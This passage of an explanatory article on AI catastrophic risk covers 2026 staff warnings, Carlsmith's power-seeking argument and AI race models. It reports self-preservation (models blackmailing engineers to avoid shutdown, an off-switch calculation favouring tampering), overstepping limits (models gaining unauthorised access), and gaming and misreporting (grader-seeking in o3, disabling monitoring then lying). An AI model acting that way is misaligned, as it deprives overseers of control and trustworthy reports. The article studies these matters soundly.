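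The July list is much longer, with 1,171 names, but it has the same problem. We don't know how many employees saw the statement and decided not to sign, so we can't calculate what percentage signed.

The September group was also unusual because Hubinger, Marks, Benton, Turner and Nanda all chose careers in AI safety, and earlier surveys found that safety researchers are far more worried than other AI researchers. Marks's remark about senior employees is a claim about everyone at the companies, so it would be more informative if true. An anonymous staff survey could check it. The 2023 survey of AI authors found no such pattern, but few of its respondents would have been senior staff at a frontier company.

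Coxon's first post passed 150 million views, Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, though the size of the audience adds nothing to the evidence. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the post with two similar resignation announcements. Jan Leike's, from OpenAI in 2024, got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's, from Anthropic in February 2026, got about a million. Coxon was less senior than Leike and his argument was not obviously new, but public opinion had changed, turning against data centres that spring.

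Lichtenberg also suggests an "information cascade". The first few people to speak use their own judgement. The next person joins in despite private doubts, assuming that the earlier speakers together probably know better. Each endorsement gives others more reason to join, so a hundred endorsements may contain only a few independent opinions. This probably explains the public's reaction better than the staff's views, since many staff had thought about the subject for years. The first posts are more likely to have changed which staff were willing to speak.

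Silence is just as hard to interpret. Some employees are surely quiet because they aren't worried, but others may be worried and afraid for their jobs, or bound by agreements with their employer. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies signed the "Right to Warn" letter, which asked companies to protect staff who criticise them over safety, according to VentureBeat. Unvested shares and the legal risks of posting about a company that is about to go public are also reasons to keep quiet. Many people simply have no firm opinion or don't use X.

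### Public disagreement

Most of those who objected publicly worked outside the frontier companies. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought the story had spread because "fear sells", and said Coxon had stumbled into a powder keg without realising it. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that many serious researchers put the chance of extinction far lower than Hubinger does. Some put it at practically zero, because they don't think today's research is leading to the jump in ability that he fears.

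Coxon told Wired that he spoke out partly because of the July breach, in which OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, interpreted the summer's incidents differently. He sees those so far as generally security failures, and thinks better security practices may be the most achievable place to start. He wouldn't predict the future and readily admitted that alignment looks much harder than his own work, so his disagreement is mainly about what to do first.

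In July, the signatories wrote that competition keeps any company from slowing down alone. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind and took part in the Palisade interviews, thinks the companies exaggerate this. "If you're doing a very dangerous thing," he told Reuters, "you should just slow down."

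## The argument that AGI could escape human control

The AI company staff who spoke out in September 2026 mostly posted conclusions, since a post on X has little room for reasons. The main argument behind their fear is about loss of control, and it is much older than their companies. In outline:

1. Companies will build highly capable AI systems that make plans and carry them out.
2. Training may give some of these systems goals that their developers did not intend.
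3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more options, more resources and no danger of shutdown, so a system that plans well has a reason to seek all three.
4. People may fail to notice this, or fail to correct it, until the systems are too powerful to correct.
5. The loss of control could then be permanent.

The best-known detailed version of the argument, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), only assumes systems that outdo the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion. These systems must also understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power over people. They don't quite have to be AGI, and the argument doesn't require them to be conscious, hate anyone or improve themselves recursively.

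Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, says this danger differs from ordinary accidents because a system that seeks power would work against the people trying to stop it. Radioactive fallout, by comparison, is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread.

### Why a harmless goal could be dangerous

The third step is called instrumental convergence, because many different goals converge on the same means, or "instruments". Someone who wants to open a bakery and someone who wants to become mayor both start by raising money. Likewise, an AI agent told to cure a disease and another told to sell shoes would both do better with more computing power, and neither could continue if someone switched it off.

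Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing its project if it keeps running, but there is a 20% chance that people will shut it down first. Its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Secretly disabling the off switch would raise that to 90%. An agent that always picks the action most likely to succeed would disable the switch, even though nobody gave it a goal of staying alive.

Now suppose there is a chance *d* that people catch the agent tampering and shut it down. If it tampers, its chance of success is 0.9 × (1 − *d*), which exceeds 72% only when *d* is below 20%. Good monitoring therefore removes the incentive to tamper. But the same agent that leaves the switch alone when *d* is 50% would disable it when *d* is 5%, so its good behaviour under close monitoring is weak evidence of how it would behave under looser monitoring.

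The calculation above includes a project and a choice of the best way to finish it, but no drive of any kind. This is a reply to the common objection that machines have no drives, since evolution gave people a will to survive and dominate and nobody is building one into software.

The argument assumes that the system chooses its actions for their effect on a lasting goal, which may be false. A chatbot answering one question has no project that a shutdown would interrupt. Carlsmith gave a 20% chance that there would be no strong incentive to build systems that plan strategically, perhaps because collections of specialised programs could do most of the work. Today's agents fit the assumption better than the chatbots of 2021 did, because they can spend a long time pursuing one assignment. The argument also depends heavily on which goals training produces, since an agent whose goal is to do what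 its operators want would have a good reason not to interfere with its off switch.

Carlsmith doubts that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see that a bad goal is bad, as some people hope. If you program an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent should make it better at losing, and won't persuade it that it ought to win. Nick Bostrom similarly argues that almost any level of intelligence could "in principle" go with almost any goal. But intelligence and good goals might still tend to go together in practice, as the philosopher David Chalmers pointed out to Carlsmith.

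### Carlsmith's 5%

Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming that the ones before it were true:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build capable systems that plan and understand power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
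| Some of those in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss of what humanity's future could have been | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. The last probability is below 100% because the machines might conceivably create a good future themselves.

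In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, in a note that didn't say which premises had changed. He had never put much trust in the exact figure. When he tried low and high guesses for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. (He has since joined Anthropic and helped write the constitution that describes how Claude should behave.)

Recent progress in AI affects the result less than one might expect. Someone who now considers the first premise certain, and changes nothing else, gets 7.9%. The big disagreements are about whether safe systems are much harder to build and whether people can contain the failures. Changing only those two premises gives these results:

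| Chance that safe systems are much harder to build | 10% chance that failures grow into permanent loss of power | 40% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 40% | 1.3% | 5.1% | 10% |
| 80% | 2.6% | 10% | 21% |

Two people who agree on the other four premises can therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of 64. This is one reason informed people's p(doom) figures vary so much, and why quoting someone's total without their premises isn't very useful.

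### Problems with multiplying

Multiplying a long series of probabilities can make a risk look too small, because most people hesitate to call anything 99% likely. If an argument has ten steps and each is 99% likely, the conclusion is about 90% likely, but a cautious person who assigns 90% to each step gets only about 35%. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy".

People also find it hard to reason from the assumption that the earlier premises are true. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, there is a 10% chance that safe systems are much harder to build and, separately, a 10% chance that failures grow out of control. If it is hard, both chances are 70%. Each averages 40%, as in Carlsmith's table, and multiplying the averages gives 16%. But the chance that both happen is the average of 1% and 49%, which is 25%. With that correction, the overall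 probability rises from 5.1% to 8%.

Carlsmith added that a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises are false. For example, a company might release a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two to his estimate of the risk.

Too few steps can have the opposite effect by hiding separate things that must all go wrong. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists as a separate precondition that some systems know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Someone who reads Carlsmith's table may not notice this requirement. There is no rule for how finely to divide an argument, and the choice can change the answer. Splitting one 65% premise into three premises of 87% each would leave the answer about the same, but someone who gives each of the three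 70% would cut it by almost half.

Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, though he admitted that by then he was used to thinking in terms of six. He also had two general doubts that regrouping the premises would not resolve: detailed visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong, and most of the people he discussed the subject with already worried about it.

### How training can produce the wrong goal

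The second step, that training may produce unintended goals, is easier to test than the others. Training strengthens any behaviour that scores well, whether or not it reflects the intended goal. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and it learned to run to the right instead. The researchers could tell the two behaviours apart only after the coin was moved.

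Language models could learn something similar about the grader, the automated process that scores their answers in training. A model that does what its developers want and one that does whatever the grader rewards will act the same as long as the grader rewards the right behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart.

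The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, made two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The team then gave both copies coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. They put the information in training documents because a model that reads it in its instructions may suspect that it is being tested.

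They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one training run:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even though in both cases it believed OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite. The gap between the two columns grew from 16 points to 78 during training. In a second experiment, Højmark and colleagues studied a different model that had learned to cheat on its tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

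None of the o3 versions had received safety training, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. Seeking a good score is also very different from seeking power. But the results are good evidence that training can produce a goal the developers didn't choose, and that more training can make the problem worse. Such a goal may also be hard to remove. Developers would normally add training examples in which the wrong goal leads to the wrong behaviour, but a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will do well on those examples too.

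### Does good behaviour carry over?

In another 2026 experiment, better training fixed a problem even in situations well outside the training examples. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe the problem in *Teaching Claude Why*. In fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's own models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, or sabotaged a rival's research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three such tests.

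Training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI resists temptation only reduced the rate to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

The best results came from quite different examples, in which a *user* faced the dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. Training on these cut the model's own misbehaviour to about zero with only 3 million tokens of text, while the lookalike dilemmas took about 85 million to do as well. It also improved the model's behaviour in a broader automated audit. The lookalike dilemmas had raised scores on the original test without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits, so they mainly made the problem harder to detect.

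In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the models had been treating the test as the start of a drama and continuing it as science fiction usually does. Consistent with this, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

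These were older models in invented situations, however, and Anthropic's experience with its newer models is less encouraging. Seven months later, in December, a member of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey reported that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

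The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues were reporting the best of many methods on one type of failure, while Lindsey was describing what often happens. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found one reason results vary. They gave two models documents about different descriptions of their intended character, then gave both models identical examples of good behaviour. The models could end up with different values, so the examples alone don't determine which values a model learns from them.

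Developers can't safely test the situation they fear most, in which an AI really could succeed in going rogue. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls this a "dangerous input". Developers have to train and test on safe inputs, so it matters a great deal whether good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones, and they can only hope that it will.

AI may help with some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best fixes also worked on new tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But all ten problems already had a benchmark, so the agents could measure whether a fix had worked. A goal that affects behaviour only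 when nobody is checking is much harder to measure.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he was still very worried about the future. Ten months later he posted his warning about extinction.

### Could today's systems escape?

In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, concluded that loss of control would require abilities "significantly surpassing those of current systems". The 2026 edition, published in February, also judged that current systems could not cause loss of control, but found early signs of the relevant abilities.

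The 2026 edition named three conditions for losing control. AI systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to use that ability, and people must give them access and permissions that would let them do harm. In laboratory tests, models that researchers had told to reach a goal "at all costs" had already switched off simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it. But agents still lost track of long tasks and couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers and copy themselves. To escape control, they would also have had to combine several such abilities over a long period in the real world, which they couldn't do.

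*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from August 2026, repeated the judgement that current abilities are insufficient, but noted growing evidence of the separate abilities involved. One reason for that judgement has weakened since February. The 2026 edition relied on figures in which the length of task an agent can finish doubled every seven months, but by November it was doubling about twice as fast.

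AI models have also misbehaved outside the laboratory. In September, OpenAI disclosed six reports of concerning behaviour by its models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026). By mid-October it had published 19 cases, most of which dated from May or June and some of which involved financial, medical or government data. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the new cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

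Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three similar incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and a fourth during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. In all four, the testers had deliberately turned off safeguards against hacking. Anthropic blamed poor security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

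None of this was loss of control in the argument's sense, because people could still stop and correct the systems. It is also weak evidence that models seek power for its own sake or for some distant goal, since Anthropic describes models that went too far in pursuing a task someone had given them. The slow discovery at OpenAI is more worrying for the fourth step, whether people notice in time. If a company can take months to find a serious incident involving a system that isn't especially good at hiding, it could take much longer with one that is.

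A loss of control may also be getting harder to notice. Developers rely heavily on reading the reasoning that models write before they answer. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

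### Why not switch it off?

Switching off an AI system that misbehaves is a good answer to most of today's problems, because frontier models run in data centres that companies control. It works less well against the AGI described in the argument, for three reasons.

First, someone has to know there is a problem. As in the off-switch calculation, a system with a long-term goal would have reason to behave well for as long as people could detect and stop it, perhaps for years after its release.

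It might also have copied itself. Carlsmith imagines a system with so many backups that people could get rid of it only by shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. That is far beyond what the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found models could do, and the largest models need specialised hardware that is hard to hide. This part of the reply depends on future systems being much better at copying themselves, or much smaller.

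Finally, people might be able to switch the system off but not want to. Carlsmith points out that an AI can gain power peacefully, by providing services that people value and paying them for their work. By the time anyone becomes suspicious, a hospital network or an army may depend on it, and whoever turns it off first may lose out to a rival who doesn't. A company can also make a lot of money from a system it doesn't fully trust.

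### Will there be warnings?

Perhaps failures will start small and people will learn from them, as they did with aircraft and medicines. This possibility is one of the main reasons Carlsmith's estimate wasn't higher. Even a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would fall far short of ending human control. Frightened governments can also do things that seemed politically impossible. The United States and other countries cut back on nuclear power after several accidents, and countries have largely avoided human cloning.

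Some of this learning followed the incidents of 2026. Anthropic changed its practices within a month and planned an independent review with METR. People who think AI will spread slowly enough to manage expect many more failures and fixes like these.

But small failures help only if people fix the cause. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiment, for example, the lookalike dilemmas made the models do better on the test that had revealed the problem but left the wider problem in place. A developer in a hurry might well have stopped there. Carlsmith adds that competition discourages careful methods, which take time and money. If AI also begins to automate its own development, there may be little time between a minor failure and a major one.

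A slow start doesn't guarantee a slow finish either. IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, borrows Ernest Hemingway's line about going bankrupt: "Gradually, and then suddenly." A system that has been waiting for its chance would look safe until resisting became worthwhile. The weakness of this reply is that it can explain away any amount of good behaviour. It would be more convincing if researchers caught models behaving well only because they expected to be watched. The o3 experiment is partial evidence of this, since the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

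The last step, permanence, is the hardest to study. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that people can't learn from an existential catastrophe and build better safeguards afterwards, so any safeguards have to be in place beforehand.

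## How AGI could unsettle states and economies, and the proposal to slow down

An AGI that did exactly what its owners wanted could still lead to a catastrophe. Two governments might race to build it and go to war over who was ahead. Mark Gubrud was already worried in 1997 about an arms race involving obedient machines. Terrorists might use AGI to make weapons, and a ruler with machine soldiers and officials might no longer need anyone's support. Companies might also replace workers faster than the workers could find other jobs.

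### Trading caution for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, built a simple model of a race to create the first powerful AI. It has five rules:

1. Chance gives each of *n* teams a capability *c* between 0 and μ (mu).
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first.
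4. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. The "enmity" *e* is 0 if the teams don't care who wins, and 1 if they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two bitter rivals, with *e* and μ both equal to 1, don't know how capable either of them is. If both have set safety at 0.80, either can gain by cutting its own to 0.79. The cut raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, and winning instead of losing is worth 0.80, so it gains 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra one-point risk of disaster, so it loses 0.005. Because the gain exceeds the loss, both teams make the cut. They keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at a safety level of 0.50, where the chance of disaster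 is 50%.

With five teams, each would have won only a fifth of the time, so the same cut loses them 0.002 instead of 0.005. The teams therefore keep cutting until safety falls to 0.20 and the chance of disaster reaches 80%. In general, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

| What the teams know (μ = 1) | Enmity | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
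| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own capability | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 67% | 83% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that this race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind.

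Extra teams can also make the race safer, but only in special conditions. If capability matters much more than cutting corners on safety, and each team knows only its own capability, strong teams don't need to cut corners. A larger group is more likely to include at least one strong team. For example, with *e* at 0.5 and μ at 6, the risk is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI determines the whole outcome, and they leave out ordinary reasons for caution, such as the risk of losing customers or being sued. Their percentages therefore aren't forecasts, but the reasoning behind them is useful. A team that thinks it will probably lose the race has little to lose by being careless.

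Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied companies that must divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, they spend more on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

Once there are more than a certain number of companies, they race even though AGI has become a bad bet for all of them. As an invented example, suppose AGI has a 30% chance of going badly whoever builds it. The winner would gain 100 if it went well, but every company would lose 300 if it went badly. The expected value of winning is then 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, or −20, so each company would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a company that drops out while a rival carries on can expect −90, because it would still suffer the disaster but could not win the prize.

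This may explain how some executives can warn about extinction and ask for regulation while they keep building, as UChicago Harris (2026) points out in its account of the paper. A rule that slows everyone would get them out of a race that none of them can safely quit on their own.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that limits on computing power can backfire. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but if there are few companies, it also makes AGI safer because they can do more safety work. If a company commits to going slowly and its rivals believe it, they may slow down too, because they no longer have to move as fast to beat it. This is more hopeful than the usual view that a company that slows down alone just loses.

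### When a state has reason to strike first

For governments, the prize could be larger than a market. A state has a "decisive strategic advantage" if its technology is so far ahead that it could take control of all the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe how people who expect AGI to give such an advantage see the choice between racing and holding back. Higher numbers are better:

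| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3 each.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that the table leaves out how racing can harm the racer. A state that hurries may lose control of its own AGI or start a war. If these risks lower the value of racing alone from 4 to, say, 2.5, then holding back becomes the best response to a rival who holds back. Racing is still the best response to a rival who races, so each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. They add that states can influence these expectations, since a country that announces a race makes its rival more likely to race.

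A state that is falling behind could also attack. Suppose its government values its independence at 100 and thinks it could stop a rival's AGI project while losing only 20. It would have reason to strike once it put the chance of the rival dominating it above 20%. If it lost only 5 by striking, any chance above 5% would be enough. A frightened government might attack because it believes AGI will bring dominance, even if that belief is wrong.

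It is disputed whether reaching AGI first would bring lasting dominance. RAND describes two views of the economic competition. In the first, rivals copy and invest until they catch up, as they have with earlier technologies, and the main uncertainty is how long that takes. In the second, AGI differs from those technologies in ways that could let the leader stay ahead permanently. The most obvious such difference is recursive self-improvement, so evidence on whether AI speeds up its own development matters to military planners as well as AI researchers.

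### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that this temptation to attack could serve as a deterrent. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, neither the United States nor China would try to gain sole control of superintelligence, because each would expect the other to sabotage the project.

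The sabotage would begin with covert operations to spoil training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, at worst, wider hostilities. Each step would give the other side a chance to back down. To keep this stable, governments would explain in advance what would provoke them, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside. Hendrycks' example of a red line is thousands of AIs doing AI research without people.

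*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky works, argues that nobody could monitor that line. AI takes over research gradually, so no single step looks like a reason to attack. This is hard to measure even from inside a company, as METR's wide estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic showed, and a foreign spy agency would have much less information.

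MIRI also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project, because developers can restore an earlier saved version of a model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both projects continued more slowly. A delay is a weak threat to a government that expects either to dominate the world or to be dominated. To deter such a government, a rival might have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which is far more likely to start a war.

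In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards, because nuclear deterrence worked when neither side could get away with striking first, whereas MAIM relies on both sides being ready to do so. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Wildeford adds in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a state may not be able to tell who sabotaged its project.

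Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. Governments would be tempted to attack a rival's superintelligence project even if nobody had written about MAIM, so it is better to agree on warnings and limits first. They also don't think a red line has to be exact. American generals have suggested they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has tested them. Sabotage doesn't have to stop a project forever either, they argue, because years of delay would give states time to set up inspections.

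The deterrence doctrine would not necessarily make a race less dangerous, though its proponents are right that a race would be dangerous without it too. A vague threat to retaliate for cyberattacks works partly because a blackout is easy to notice. A bid for superintelligence is harder to recognize, and a government that mistakes an ordinary training run for one could start the war that the doctrine is meant to prevent. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes this difficulty its main objection.

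Mazarr proposes that the two countries watch each other closely, keep up in AI, promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and above all make themselves hard to hurt, including through better cybersecurity, protected power grids and spare data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want to make the American AI industry resilient enough that a rival would gain little by attacking it.

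These plans seem most promising if superintelligence arrives gradually and is much better at some things than others, as Mazarr expects, because no rival would then suddenly become all-powerful. If automated research instead produced a sudden leap, a government might doubt that a promise and a well-defended power grid were enough to protect it.

### What security and foreign policy experts expect

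*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 practitioners, the people who would have to manage such a crisis. The survey ran between April and July 2026, and 87% of respondents had worked or were working for the US government. Of all respondents, 54% thought AI would raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7% thought it would lower it.

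When asked to rank the three greatest threats from AI to national security, 72% of respondents included misuse by adversaries, such as biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came next at 51%, followed by the gradual handing of decisions to AI and security flaws in AI systems, both at 39%. In a separate question about military uses, the biggest concern was AI speeding up operations beyond commanders' ability to control them. Almost all respondents (96%) wanted people to make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

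The median respondent expected AGI in 2032 and put the chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years at 33%. Estimates of that chance varied widely, with the middle half running from 15% to 75%. A majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%, so many respondents must have understood "outside human control" to include things that people would survive, such as an agent that escapes control on a network for a week.

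The survey's headline result is that 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. But only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions, so the 61% is about 34 people, fewer than a third of the whole sample. About nine of those 34 put the risk in the same range as their limit, not above it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found respondents through professional contacts and those contacts' recommendations, and they acknowledge that people who already saw AI as an important policy issue may have been more likely to take part. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these dangers, supported the work.

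The Council on Foreign Relations, another American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts about the world in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that only 5% expected domestic institutions such as courts and regulators to keep up with AI. More than 80% expected a patchwork of rules around the world. The experts thought an agreement between the United States and China was the most likely route to binding rules, and more than 70% thought a serious AI accident was the most likely cause of change.

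### Misuse and the flood of software flaws

Cybersecurity offers some evidence of what happens when AI makes a dangerous skill easier to acquire. By mid-November 2026, people had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities (mistakes in programs that attackers could use to break in) that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The increase appears to help criminals and hostile states.

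The best counter-argument is that defenders can use the same tools. Once a friendly researcher finds a flaw and a company fixes it, attackers can no longer use it. The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so most of the new discoveries have not led to attacks. In the security survey, 78% of practitioners also named cybersecurity and defence among the areas that could benefit most from AI.

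But if attackers keep exploiting 1.4% of flaws while the total doubles from 50,000 to 100,000, the number they exploit would also double, from 700 to about 1,400. Flaws also take longer to fix than to find. In a critical review of the flaws that Anthropic's AI had found, VulnCheck counted 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the people who maintain the software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The outcome for those still unfixed depends on whether attackers find them before the maintainers fix them. The practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expected AI to favour attackers at first.

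The reassuring part of this record may not carry over to biological weapons. A company can send out a software fix within hours, but a vaccine takes much longer, and a single release of a pathogen could be enough to cause a disaster. However, making a pathogen takes materials and laboratory skill as well as instructions, so better advice from an AI removes only one obstacle.

### Power in few hands

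Even a dictator needs soldiers to obey orders and officials to collect taxes, and both can refuse. If AGI and robots could do this work, a small group might hold power without much support from anyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this among the catastrophes that perfectly aligned AGI could cause, because it would be doing what its owners asked.

A milder shift of power toward AI companies may have begun. About 70% of the experts in the Council on Foreign Relations survey thought frontier AI companies would be the most powerful non-state actors by 2035. They also worried about regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the officials who are supposed to regulate them. In June 2026, the heads of several AI companies joined world leaders at the G7 summit, which shows they have political influence, though far less power than control of an army would give them.

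The main reason to expect otherwise is that AI spreads as competitors copy methods and hire each other's staff, and as cheaper training lets more of them take part. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite Stanford AI Index figures showing that the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17 points in 2023 to about 3 in 2026. In the Council on Foreign Relations survey, 54% of respondents expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to build frontier AI by 2035, while 46% expected only a few. Brandt and Segal think respondents split mainly over whether progress will keep requiring huge amounts of computing power.

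Spreading AI among more groups mostly replaces one danger with others. If dozens of groups have frontier AI, no single group can easily dominate the rest, but more of them can misuse it. A similar tradeoff appears in models of the AI race. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams to make the race safer, but this would also give more power to whoever ran the merged team.

### Rapid job loss

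Technology has been replacing workers for centuries without causing permanent mass unemployment. People moved from farms to factories and then to offices, because machines made some goods cheaper and people spent the savings on other things. The fear about AGI is that it could do the new jobs too. With high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), it is hard to say what work people would move into next.

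Economists have good reason to expect that people would still have some work even if machines were better at everything, because there may not be enough machines to do it all. It would then make sense to use the machines where their advantage is greatest and leave other work to people, much as a surgeon who types fast still employs a typist. But that work might not pay a living wage, and the argument gets weaker as computing power gets cheaper.

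A stronger reason for calm is that employers adopt technology slowly. Laws, habits, old equipment and customers who prefer a person all delay adoption, and American factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity. Slower adoption would leave fewer people out of work at once. If 3% of workers lose their jobs to AI each year and take six months to find another, about 1.5% of the workforce is out of work for this reason at any time. At 20% a year, it would be 10%, and people would probably take longer to find jobs.

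AGI might spread quickly because it is software, though plumbers' and nurses' jobs would be safe until robots could do them. The Council on Foreign Relations experts named labour market disruption as one of their top concerns. About 68% also thought most of the productivity gains would go to rich countries or a small number of private actors, so even a country that kept its jobs could miss out.

### Six weeks, or until 2040

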